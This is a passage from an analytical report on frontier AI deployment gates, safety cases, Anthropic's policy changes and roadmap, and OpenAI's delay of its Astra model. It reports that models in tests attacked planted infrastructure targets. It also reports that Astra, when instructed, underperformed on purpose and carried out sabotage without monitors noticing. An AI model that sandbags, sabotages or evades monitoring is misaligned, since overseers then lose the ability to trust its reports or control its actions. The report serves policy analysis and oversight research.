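- a default, which applies if the evidence is missing or unconvincing
- exceptions, the circumstances in which the model may pass anyway

The table compares four company policies and three sets of public rules.

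| Gate | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Tests cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold | A report that the required safeguards are in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable models | A competitor crosses the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
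| Anthropic's policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, plus some new models | A risk report that explains why going ahead is justified | The same two people; also the board and a trust if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks | Delay in two competitive situations; otherwise the company's judgment | None needed outside those situations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | High: no deployment. Critical: safeguards also required during development | A rival has already released a similar model |
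| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A critical capability level | A safety case for misuse and some other risks | A company governance body | No general release; for some risks, no large-scale internal use | The company presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Any model with systemic risk, before it goes on the market | A risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Lighter duties for models similar to ones already shown to be safe |
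| California's SB 53 (2025) | Release of a new frontier model | A published framework and a report on the model | The developer | The release can go ahead, but the state can seek a fine | Redactions, for example for security |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer | Much as in California | Much as in California |

The most important feature of a deployment gate is what happens by default when the required evidence is missing. This report uses the term only for a process that blocks a model's release until the evidence is available, not for one that requires the same evidence but allows release with an explanation when it is missing.

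The two American state laws require disclosure but contain no gate by that test. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature agreed to replace it with a version close to California's law. The replacement takes effect in January 2027.

California's law does have an indirect effect, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that ignored a stop it had written into its framework could be fined up to $1 million. However, the leading developers have written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU Code, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements. A promise to delay a model may therefore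 be easier to enforce if the company has repeated it in the legal document.

The EU has the only public rules in the table that can stop a release. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, the Trump administration was working in August on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that companies briefed on the process still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

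The company policies can also stop a release, but each company writes its own rules, judges the evidence and can amend the rules. In both versions of Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them. An amendment can have the same effect as an exception that the policy doesn't list, as when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before activating it.

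According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It promised to acknowledge any such exception publicly and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This second condition is hard to apply when several developers use the same reasoning, because each can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the danger the others have already created.

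### Where the gate stands

A developer can place a gate before or during training, before internal deployment, or before public release. A later gate allows a decision based on better evidence, but by then more of the possible harms could already have occurred.

Before training, there is no model to test, so a gate has to be based on the security of the training environment and a forecast of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's older policy had a gate during training. If a model in training became at least as capable as one that already needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. This kind of gate protects mainly against theft, since a thief can steal a partly trained model and finish training it.

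Before internal deployment, the developer can test the real model, but its own engineers are waiting to use it. Anthropic introduced its first review of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to the model's system card (a report on its testing), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version for misalignment before widespread internal use, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's systems. A day is short, but checking beforehand is much better than checking afterwards. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

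A gate at public release is well timed to prevent misuse by customers, who cannot access the model before then, but it is too late to prevent harms that can begin during internal use.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, which showed that even a gate before internal deployment leaves a gap. Developers have to run evaluations to decide whether a model may pass the gate, so the testing needs its own protections, whatever the result. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.

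Anthropic's current policy relies more on reviewing decisions after they are made. Each risk report must discuss the company's decisions since the last report to use certain new models internally, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This may make managers more careful, but it can't prevent harm that occurs before the report.

### Safety cases

If the evidence at a gate is only a set of test results, the decision-makers have to work out what the results prove. A safety case sets out that reasoning for them. It starts with a claim about a system in a stated use, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. The offshore oil industry's use of safety cases is a well-known example. After 167 people died in the Piper Alpha platform fire in 1988, Britain required operators to write a safety case for each installation and have the regulator accept it.

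OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra can be laid out in this form. The top claim is that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe cyber harm. OpenAI names two routes to such harm, so the claim has two branches:

| Smaller claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Malicious users will not get dangerous help | Training to refuse, filters, jailbreak testing, restricted access to the strongest hacking functions |
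| The model will not cause harm by its own unauthorised actions | Alignment tests, and monitoring that can stop a task |

For the second branch, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

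These are good results, but a score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of such situations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent tests would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 300 clean tests would only just rule out a rate of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate there would still be about 540 incidents in 54,000 comparable situations. Most real tasks are less tempting than OpenAI's test, which helps. The possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it would hurt.

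A safety case also shows which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Monitoring is supposed to catch the model if its alignment fails, and it works partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, the case for monitoring depends more on the alignment tests than listing the two as separate protections suggests.

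OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because, it says, new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. With their safety cases, AI developers mostly have to convince their own managers, whereas Britain's offshore operators had to convince a regulator.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a safety case argues that a system has met a standard, while the company's risk reports describe the level of risk, whatever it is. A company can be more honest in a report that doesn't have to show its system met a standard. But a deployment gate needs a standard, so a risk report can inform the decision to hold a model back but can't require it.

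### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if the company could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were also impossible, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to do either.

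Version 3.0 removed this default on 24 February 2026. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
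- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safety measures. If a competitor has a clearly better one that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

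Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is. That situation is likely and probably the most dangerous one. Anthropic left it out on purpose because it thinks stopping unilaterally would do the least good there.

#### The collective-action argument

Anthropic worried that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, because the world's risk depends on all frontier developers together. A careful developer that stops also loses some of its influence on policy and the advanced models it needs for safety research. By this reasoning, a company that stops to keep its own risk low can increase the total risk. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

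Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy couldn't handle that situation. One was that the thresholds turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.

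The second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to lead to rules for everyone. The third was that some of the later requirements, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic could have defined those requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

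The argument for giving up delays is strongest when the pause is long or indefinite. It is weaker against fixed delays, because a leading developer loses little of its position in a few weeks, and that may be enough time to finish a filter or secure a computing cluster.

#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and defended it on different grounds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff who had worked urgently towards ASL-3 did not do the same for ASL-4. They could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the models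 took longer to reach the threshold.

The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people who assessed the risks. If they declared that a model had crossed the line, the company would have to stop, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Such pressure is a serious problem for any gate, because a harsher default gives the company more to gain from deciding that the trigger has not been met.

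Karnofsky also describes what he calls the grey zone, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that zone would look alarmist, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, which a company that has dropped out cannot do.

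He thought a unilateral pause could be right under some future circumstances, but had little confidence that anyone could define them in advance. In April, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic might pause even outside the listed situations, and in November Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models.

Some outsiders saw a broken promise. One critic, commenting on the post, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and dismissing the suggestion that the company would change the security requirements before it had to meet them. Karnofsky acknowledged that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

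#### Williams and Freund's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but ended up more positive than negative. Their main objection is that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the reports and goals that Anthropic offered in exchange.

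They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem. It could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Neither would have required a pause. As things stand, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

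Williams and Freund concede that the old commitment always had an escape clause and that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add new measures. The escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third option and note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

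Their most useful observation for a planner is that Anthropic has switched its baseline. The old policy started from strong future protections, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not keep up. The new one starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will raise if it has a clear lead or its competitors do better. When Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, it can therefore deploy a model that the old policy would have held back. Such uncertainty will be normal, since developers know little about one another's unreleased models and protections.

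Karnofsky also said in February that he did not expect any frontier company to unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like this, a prediction that was soon tested.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

Six months later, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra and cited its Preparedness Framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
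| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days |

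The trigger worked well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company acted without waiting for proof because it could not rule the ability out. It also told the White House about the delay, although it was not required to.

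By default, OpenAI's framework required a complete halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI stopped only the activities that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. This was consistent with the framework because OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical only on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient.

That may have been sensible, since a complete halt would have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to build the safeguards. But the sequence shows a weakness in any gate triggered by a formal rating, because the company chooses when to issue the rating. A safer rule would apply the default as soon as the company can no longer rule out the capability, with a written list of the work that may continue.

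OpenAI also had no standard for Critical-level safeguards when Astra reached the gate. It wrote the standard during the delay and then judged that it had met it, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

Some of the delay would have happened without the framework. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Managers respond more readily to such an incident than to a threshold, and it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of test results alone.

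Still, the delay had drawbacks for OpenAI and its users. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running a trained model) it monitored. A significant number of research tasks were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and that the company at first limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

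Whether this refutes Karnofsky depends on what counts as significant. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI showed that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks when it can see how to finish the safeguards. We can infer little from this about what a company would do if the missing measure needed years, as security against state attackers probably does.

### Claude Mythos Preview

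Anthropic had held back a model four months earlier, but its gate was not a factor in the decision. Employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the new policy came out. The model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

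A footnote in the system card states that this decision was not made because of the policy's requirements. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low under the thresholds it does have. Anthropic's managers restricted the model on their own judgment. That worked in this case, but it gives no assurance about the next model, and outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from the policy.

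The restriction provided more time. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the first users were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme.

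In a staged release, a developer can approve access for some users before others, but it is harder to define what triggers the gate. Anthropic's policy calls for a published analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and it published one for Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late, because partners seem to have had the model earlier. The dispute is about whether giving a model to selected companies counts as deploying it. A gate for staged releases would need to specify each group of users and the evidence required before that group gets access.

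## Anthropic's published safety roadmap in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The company has since revised the list several times and kept the old wording online, so outsiders can check how well its safety work keeps to schedule.

### How the roadmap works

Anthropic sorts most of its goals into four areas: security (keeping attackers from stealing or tampering with its models), safeguards (keeping users from doing harm with them), alignment (how the models behave of their own accord) and policy (what governments should do). Each goal has a target date and a description of the intended result, and for some goals Anthropic also states how confident it is. Anthropic's *Previous goals* page archives the wording of goals it has completed, retired or substantially changed.

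Anthropic's policy describes the roadmap's contents as public goals on which it will openly grade its progress, rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic can change the goals, though it says it will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it couldn't meet it. The company hopes public dates will act as a "forcing function", because many of the goals require departments to cooperate, sometimes at the expense of commercial priorities. It believes its earlier policy had this effect on ASL-3.

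Anthropic shares the complete roadmap with all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The public version leaves out details that might help competitors or attackers.

### The goals and their outcomes

Anthropic had twelve goals between February and October 2026, counting its two security research projects separately. The table shows each goal's status on 19 October, when Anthropic last revised the list.

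| Goal | Original target | Revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security:** start one to three "moonshot" research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Done by 2 April, with two projects |
| **Security:** first phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| **Security:** prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | New name, slightly broader aim | Achieved |
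| **Security:** finish a "strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October: physical security of data centres, and platform security | Open |
| **Safeguards:** internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| **Safeguards:** find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | None | Done on 6 October |
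| **Safeguards:** fully automated investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| **Alignment:** uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Wording clarified in July | Retired, with no dated successor |
| **Several areas:** "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all critical AI development, with AI helping to review them | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| **Policy:** proposals for managing risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete on 8 July |
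| **Policy:** proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open |
| **Policy:** proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open |

Anthropic graded six of its roadmap goals as completed, one as retired and none as missed, with five still open. Two of the completed goals, starting the research projects and writing the data report, were preparatory steps that the company had been highly confident of completing.

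#### The mock secure research environment

Anthropic's moonshots are research projects on protecting its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company listed seven candidates in February, and by April it had picked one of them and added a new one. The project from the original list was to simulate AI research on a small scale under extreme security, including isolated networks, to find out how much such conditions would slow researchers down. Its first phase was only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. A study like this provides the lead-time estimate that backward scheduling needs.

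Anthropic originally allowed six weeks for this phase, but on 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it extended the phase to six months, ending on 30 September. It wanted to use the resources instead to speed up its general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

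In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the lost productivity, and drawn up an inventory of controls, some of which it was already putting into production. A working prototype is more than the first phase required. However, the company had set aside the physical security controls in the project's description, "in favor of other work". "Broadly achieved" is a fair grade for the work as a whole, but the public update gives no figures for cost or lead time, so outsiders still can't tell how long full implementation would take.

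The second project went more smoothly. It aims to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker who secretly altered a model would be found out. A prototype now runs on Anthropic's production systems, and related checks on internal traffic have caught one rare, harmless fault.

#### The jailbreak-finding system

The archive has the fullest account of the goal that Anthropic met early. The company ran its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-filter pairs and tied in the other.

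The 24 results are not independent, because each question appears three times. But even counting only the eight questions, and treating each as a coin flip between equally good competitors, the chance of winning all of them would be

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

so luck is an unlikely explanation. The doubts are about scope. The original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, while the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged the result, although it plans to publish more details.

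The automated system's speed may matter more than its score. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. If it can replace most of the bounty, a company could finish testing its filters on a new model within days of finishing training.

#### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The goal was to make its checks on this more systematic, and the results by October were mixed:

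- Anthropic kept the public document up to date.
- It used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments.
- It tested its arguments about alignment on models that it had deliberately made misaligned, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely.

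The shortfall was in the parts of the alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability. Anthropic had been highly confident about those parts and only moderately confident about interpretability. A roadmap that records confidence in advance makes such surprises visible, and the ITRS colours had a similar purpose.

Dropping a check that finds nothing is reasonable, but retiring the whole goal was a greater loss. Anthropic did so while it considers which alignment goals are most effective, and it set no date for deciding. It kept only a promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The retired text also included a longer-term aim that released models, unless jailbroken, should only rarely violate the Constitution egregiously in real use. This was the closest the roadmap came to a measurable alignment target.

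### The threshold arrives

At the end of the roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could do all the work of large, first-rate research groups, or speed it up enormously, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. By then it expects to have accomplished most of its goals, including the moonshots, the jailbreak testing, the automated investigations, "eyes on everything" and the alignment measures.

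Anthropic updated its safety goals but not the forecasts that were supposed to explain their dates. The October roadmap repeats this passage unchanged from the 5 May version, including the date of early 2027. It still lists measures for upholding the Constitution among the expected achievements, although Anthropic retired that goal the same day. Both versions, published five months apart, have a section on novel weapons headed "Potential advances in the next few months".

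A week after the October revision, Anthropic filed its first public S-1, the document that an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of its warning about AI-accelerated progress:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
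- **10 November:** It said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The basis was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not "what we have observed from current models".

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, Anthropic still put that model below the threshold but called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets an expected doubling of the rate of progress count. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the roadmap would still have been planning for early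 2027.

#### What was ready on 10 November

Anthropic's policy has its own list of measures for this threshold, most of which correspond to goals in the roadmap.

| Planned measure | Status on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Two projects broadly complete, without the physical controls |
| "Eyes on everything" | Open, due 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, but with less adversarial testing than planned and no dated goal |
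| Jailbreak testing that outdoes the bug bounty | Complete |
| Risk reports on all of these, with outside review | August report published; next one due by February 2027 |

The other four open goals were the automated investigations, the general security improvements and the two policy proposals.

Anthropic states in its policy that it "will" carry out the measures in the table, but it gives no deadline and doesn't say that they must be ready before a model crosses the threshold. Stricter duties apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed it. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers such a model and has important redactions. Since Anthropic had determined that its current models were below the threshold, it could argue that this duty did not yet apply.

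Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead extends to a model it will "imminently develop". In the filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A trigger based on expectations is supposed to give a company time to act, but the company loses much of that benefit if it has not decided in advance what to do.

Nothing in the roadmap called for the pause in general releases that, as Eadicicco reported, Anthropic announced twenty days later.

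#### How late the goals are

The slack for each goal depends on when the threshold is crossed, so the next table uses three possible dates. The first is 15 July 2026, because METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. The second is the date of the filing, and the third is 1 March 2027, which stands for the roadmap's "early 2027". The figures assume that Anthropic meets each remaining target exactly on time.

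| Crossing date | Jailbreak testing (6 October 2026) | "Eyes on everything" and automated investigations (1 January 2027) | General security improvements (1 July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | −83 days | −170 days | −351 days |
| 10 November 2026 | 35 days | −52 days | −233 days |
| 1 March 2027 | 146 days | 59 days | −122 days |

The security improvements are late in every row. Anthropic evidently accepted this, because the improvements have had a July 2027 target since at least May and are not among the achievements it expected by early 2027. In Anthropic's defence, early 2027 was the earliest plausible date, not a central estimate, and many of the improvements will be in place before the last one is finished. But a planner who works from the early end of the forecast, as seems wise for a severe hazard, would have started this work sooner or set an earlier date for the most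 important items.

Whether "eyes on everything" is ready in time depends on what Anthropic meant by its November announcement. If it expected the doubling to show up in models due in the spring, the records could still be ready in time. If the doubling was already under way, the company was doing its most sensitive research for weeks or months without the monitoring it had planned for that stage.

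### What is missing from the chart

Anthropic's document has some of the features that Garcia and Bray wanted. A reader can trace how the automated research threshold leads to the need for security against the best-resourced attackers, and how that need leads to the mock research environment. Anthropic listed seven candidate projects as alternatives and set a decision point two weeks after the first phase. It also revised its goals on six dates in about eight months, which is close to the pace that frontier AI requires.

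The roadmap's weakest part is the connection between the two sets of dates. In the semiconductor tables, moving a headline date a year earlier by default moved every row tied to it, but Anthropic's goals have no such rule. In October the company extended its security list but kept the July 2027 deadline, even though it announced three weeks later that it had met the threshold. Anthropic may have had good practical reasons for keeping the deadline, but it would have had to state them if the dates had been linked.

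Most goals also lack a driver. The jailbreak goal had one, since a team could measure its work against the bounty's results. The security goal calls for completing a strong majority of the items on a list. This is easy to count, but it is an odd standard because Anthropic introduces the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link. A company could complete 90 percent of the list and still leave open the one route that an attacker uses.

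Several of the policy's requirements have no dated goal. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach RAND SL4 and stop anyone, even the chief executive, from getting round the rules on using a model, but its roadmap sets neither as a goal. The company could publish a date for the next piece of research toward these recommendations without promising to meet them alone. Novel weapons have only an if-then rule. The alignment part of the roadmap has had no dated goal since October, and a red cell there would be more useful than a blank one.

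### Flexible goals or binding ones

The May revision is the best argument for flexibility. If the first phase had been binding, Anthropic would have had to keep people studying isolated networks when it believed they could do more good elsewhere. Keeping the alignment goal would have meant continuing a review that found nothing new. Flexible goals may also make it easier for the company to grade itself honestly, since admitting that it has fallen behind doesn't require it to stop work or withdraw a model.

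In GovAI's analysis, Williams and Freund count the roadmap among the better parts of the new policy. They think the roadmap's concrete near-term steps make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, but note that Anthropic is effectively "grading its own homework".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The record so far partly supports this view. Anthropic promised to try not to weaken any goal on the grounds that it couldn't carry it out, but it can always say that it weakened a goal because it preferred to do other work. A team that has lost its staff to another project can't carry out its goal either, and outsiders can't tell whether the staff were moved for a good reason or the goal was neglected.

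Some of the goals are also very hard to fail. Anthropic can meet the goal on the pace of AI development by either publishing proposals or explaining why it decided not to. (It will probably publish proposals, since Amodei has already proposed legal speed limits.) The data retention goal was similar. After finishing its report, Anthropic had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It decided not to set one because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving.

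Having outside experts grade the roadmap's goals would fix much of this without making the goals binding. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough. The risk report is a better opportunity, because Anthropic must discuss there any changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. When outside experts review a whole risk report, they could grade each goal against its original wording. They would also see the unredacted evidence, which matters for goals like the mock research environment, about which the public has only a paragraph of information.

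Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish their own roadmaps. Williams and Freund expressed the same hope in March, when they counted eleven other companies with frontier safety frameworks. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a comparable list of dated goals, and it is unclear whether any other developer has published one. With a single roadmap and less than a year of results, nobody can yet say whether a slip of four and a half months is unusual or typical for this kind of work.

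## Where hazards do not behave like market demands

Roadmapping gets its urgency from customers. A supplier who delivered a chipmaking tool four and a half months late risked losing an order, but Anthropic faced no such risk when it gave itself four and a half more months to study isolated research networks. Roadmapping relies on customers in six ways that Garcia and Bray mostly treat as obvious, and all six fail at least in part for severe AI hazards.

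### Whoever has the need will state it and pay

Garcia and Bray want key customers to take part when a company draws up its roadmap. Drivers who want cheaper driving can tell the carmaker and then buy the car. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model that helped to cause it, so they would have no purchase to withhold. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a transaction imposes on people outside it. The harm could be enormous, since Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

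The filters that block help with biological weapons are a good example. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models and reduce the company's profit margin. A rival could save that money by dropping its filters. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each company gains by dropping them and everyone ends up less safe.

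Customers won't pay enough for safeguards whose benefits are spread across everyone. Suppose a filter prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each person gains a little over one cent a year. At a cost of $50 million, the filter would be well worth having, but nobody choosing between two AI models would pay noticeably more for that benefit. Some customers would pay to have the filter removed, including scientists it blocks by mistake and the few people it is meant to stop.

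Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because their ordinary customers gain almost nothing from screening orders for dangerous sequences. US federal law does not require screening, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Planners can, however, start from a need that doesn't come from a buyer. Garcia and Bray describe a 1993 method that the US Department of Energy used for environmental restoration and waste management, where nobody buys the cleaned-up site. The department's planners began with legal requirements and the milestones it had already promised, looked for issues that might stop it from meeting them, traced those issues to their causes and turned the results into budgeted activities. Garcia and Bray call this an issue-oriented roadmap and consider it fundamentally different from their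 own method, but it suits AI hazards better because it doesn't depend on a buyer. A developer could likewise fill the top band of its chart with legal requirements and its own commitments. It would still lack the department's public budget, so regulation, liability or insurance would have to make somebody pay for the work.

### The need comes before the technology

Developers find out what a general-purpose AI model can do only after they have trained it. A roadmap for such a model is therefore much closer to the emerging technology roadmaps that Garcia and Bray left out of their guide than to a roadmap for the fuel-efficient car.

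They discover many of the hazards afterwards too. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will then be needed.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the harms are older than language models, and people already wanted protection from epidemics and burglars. Developers learn late which model makes which harm easier, and how. They can therefore fill in the top band of the roadmap early, even if they have to keep redrawing the lines beneath it.

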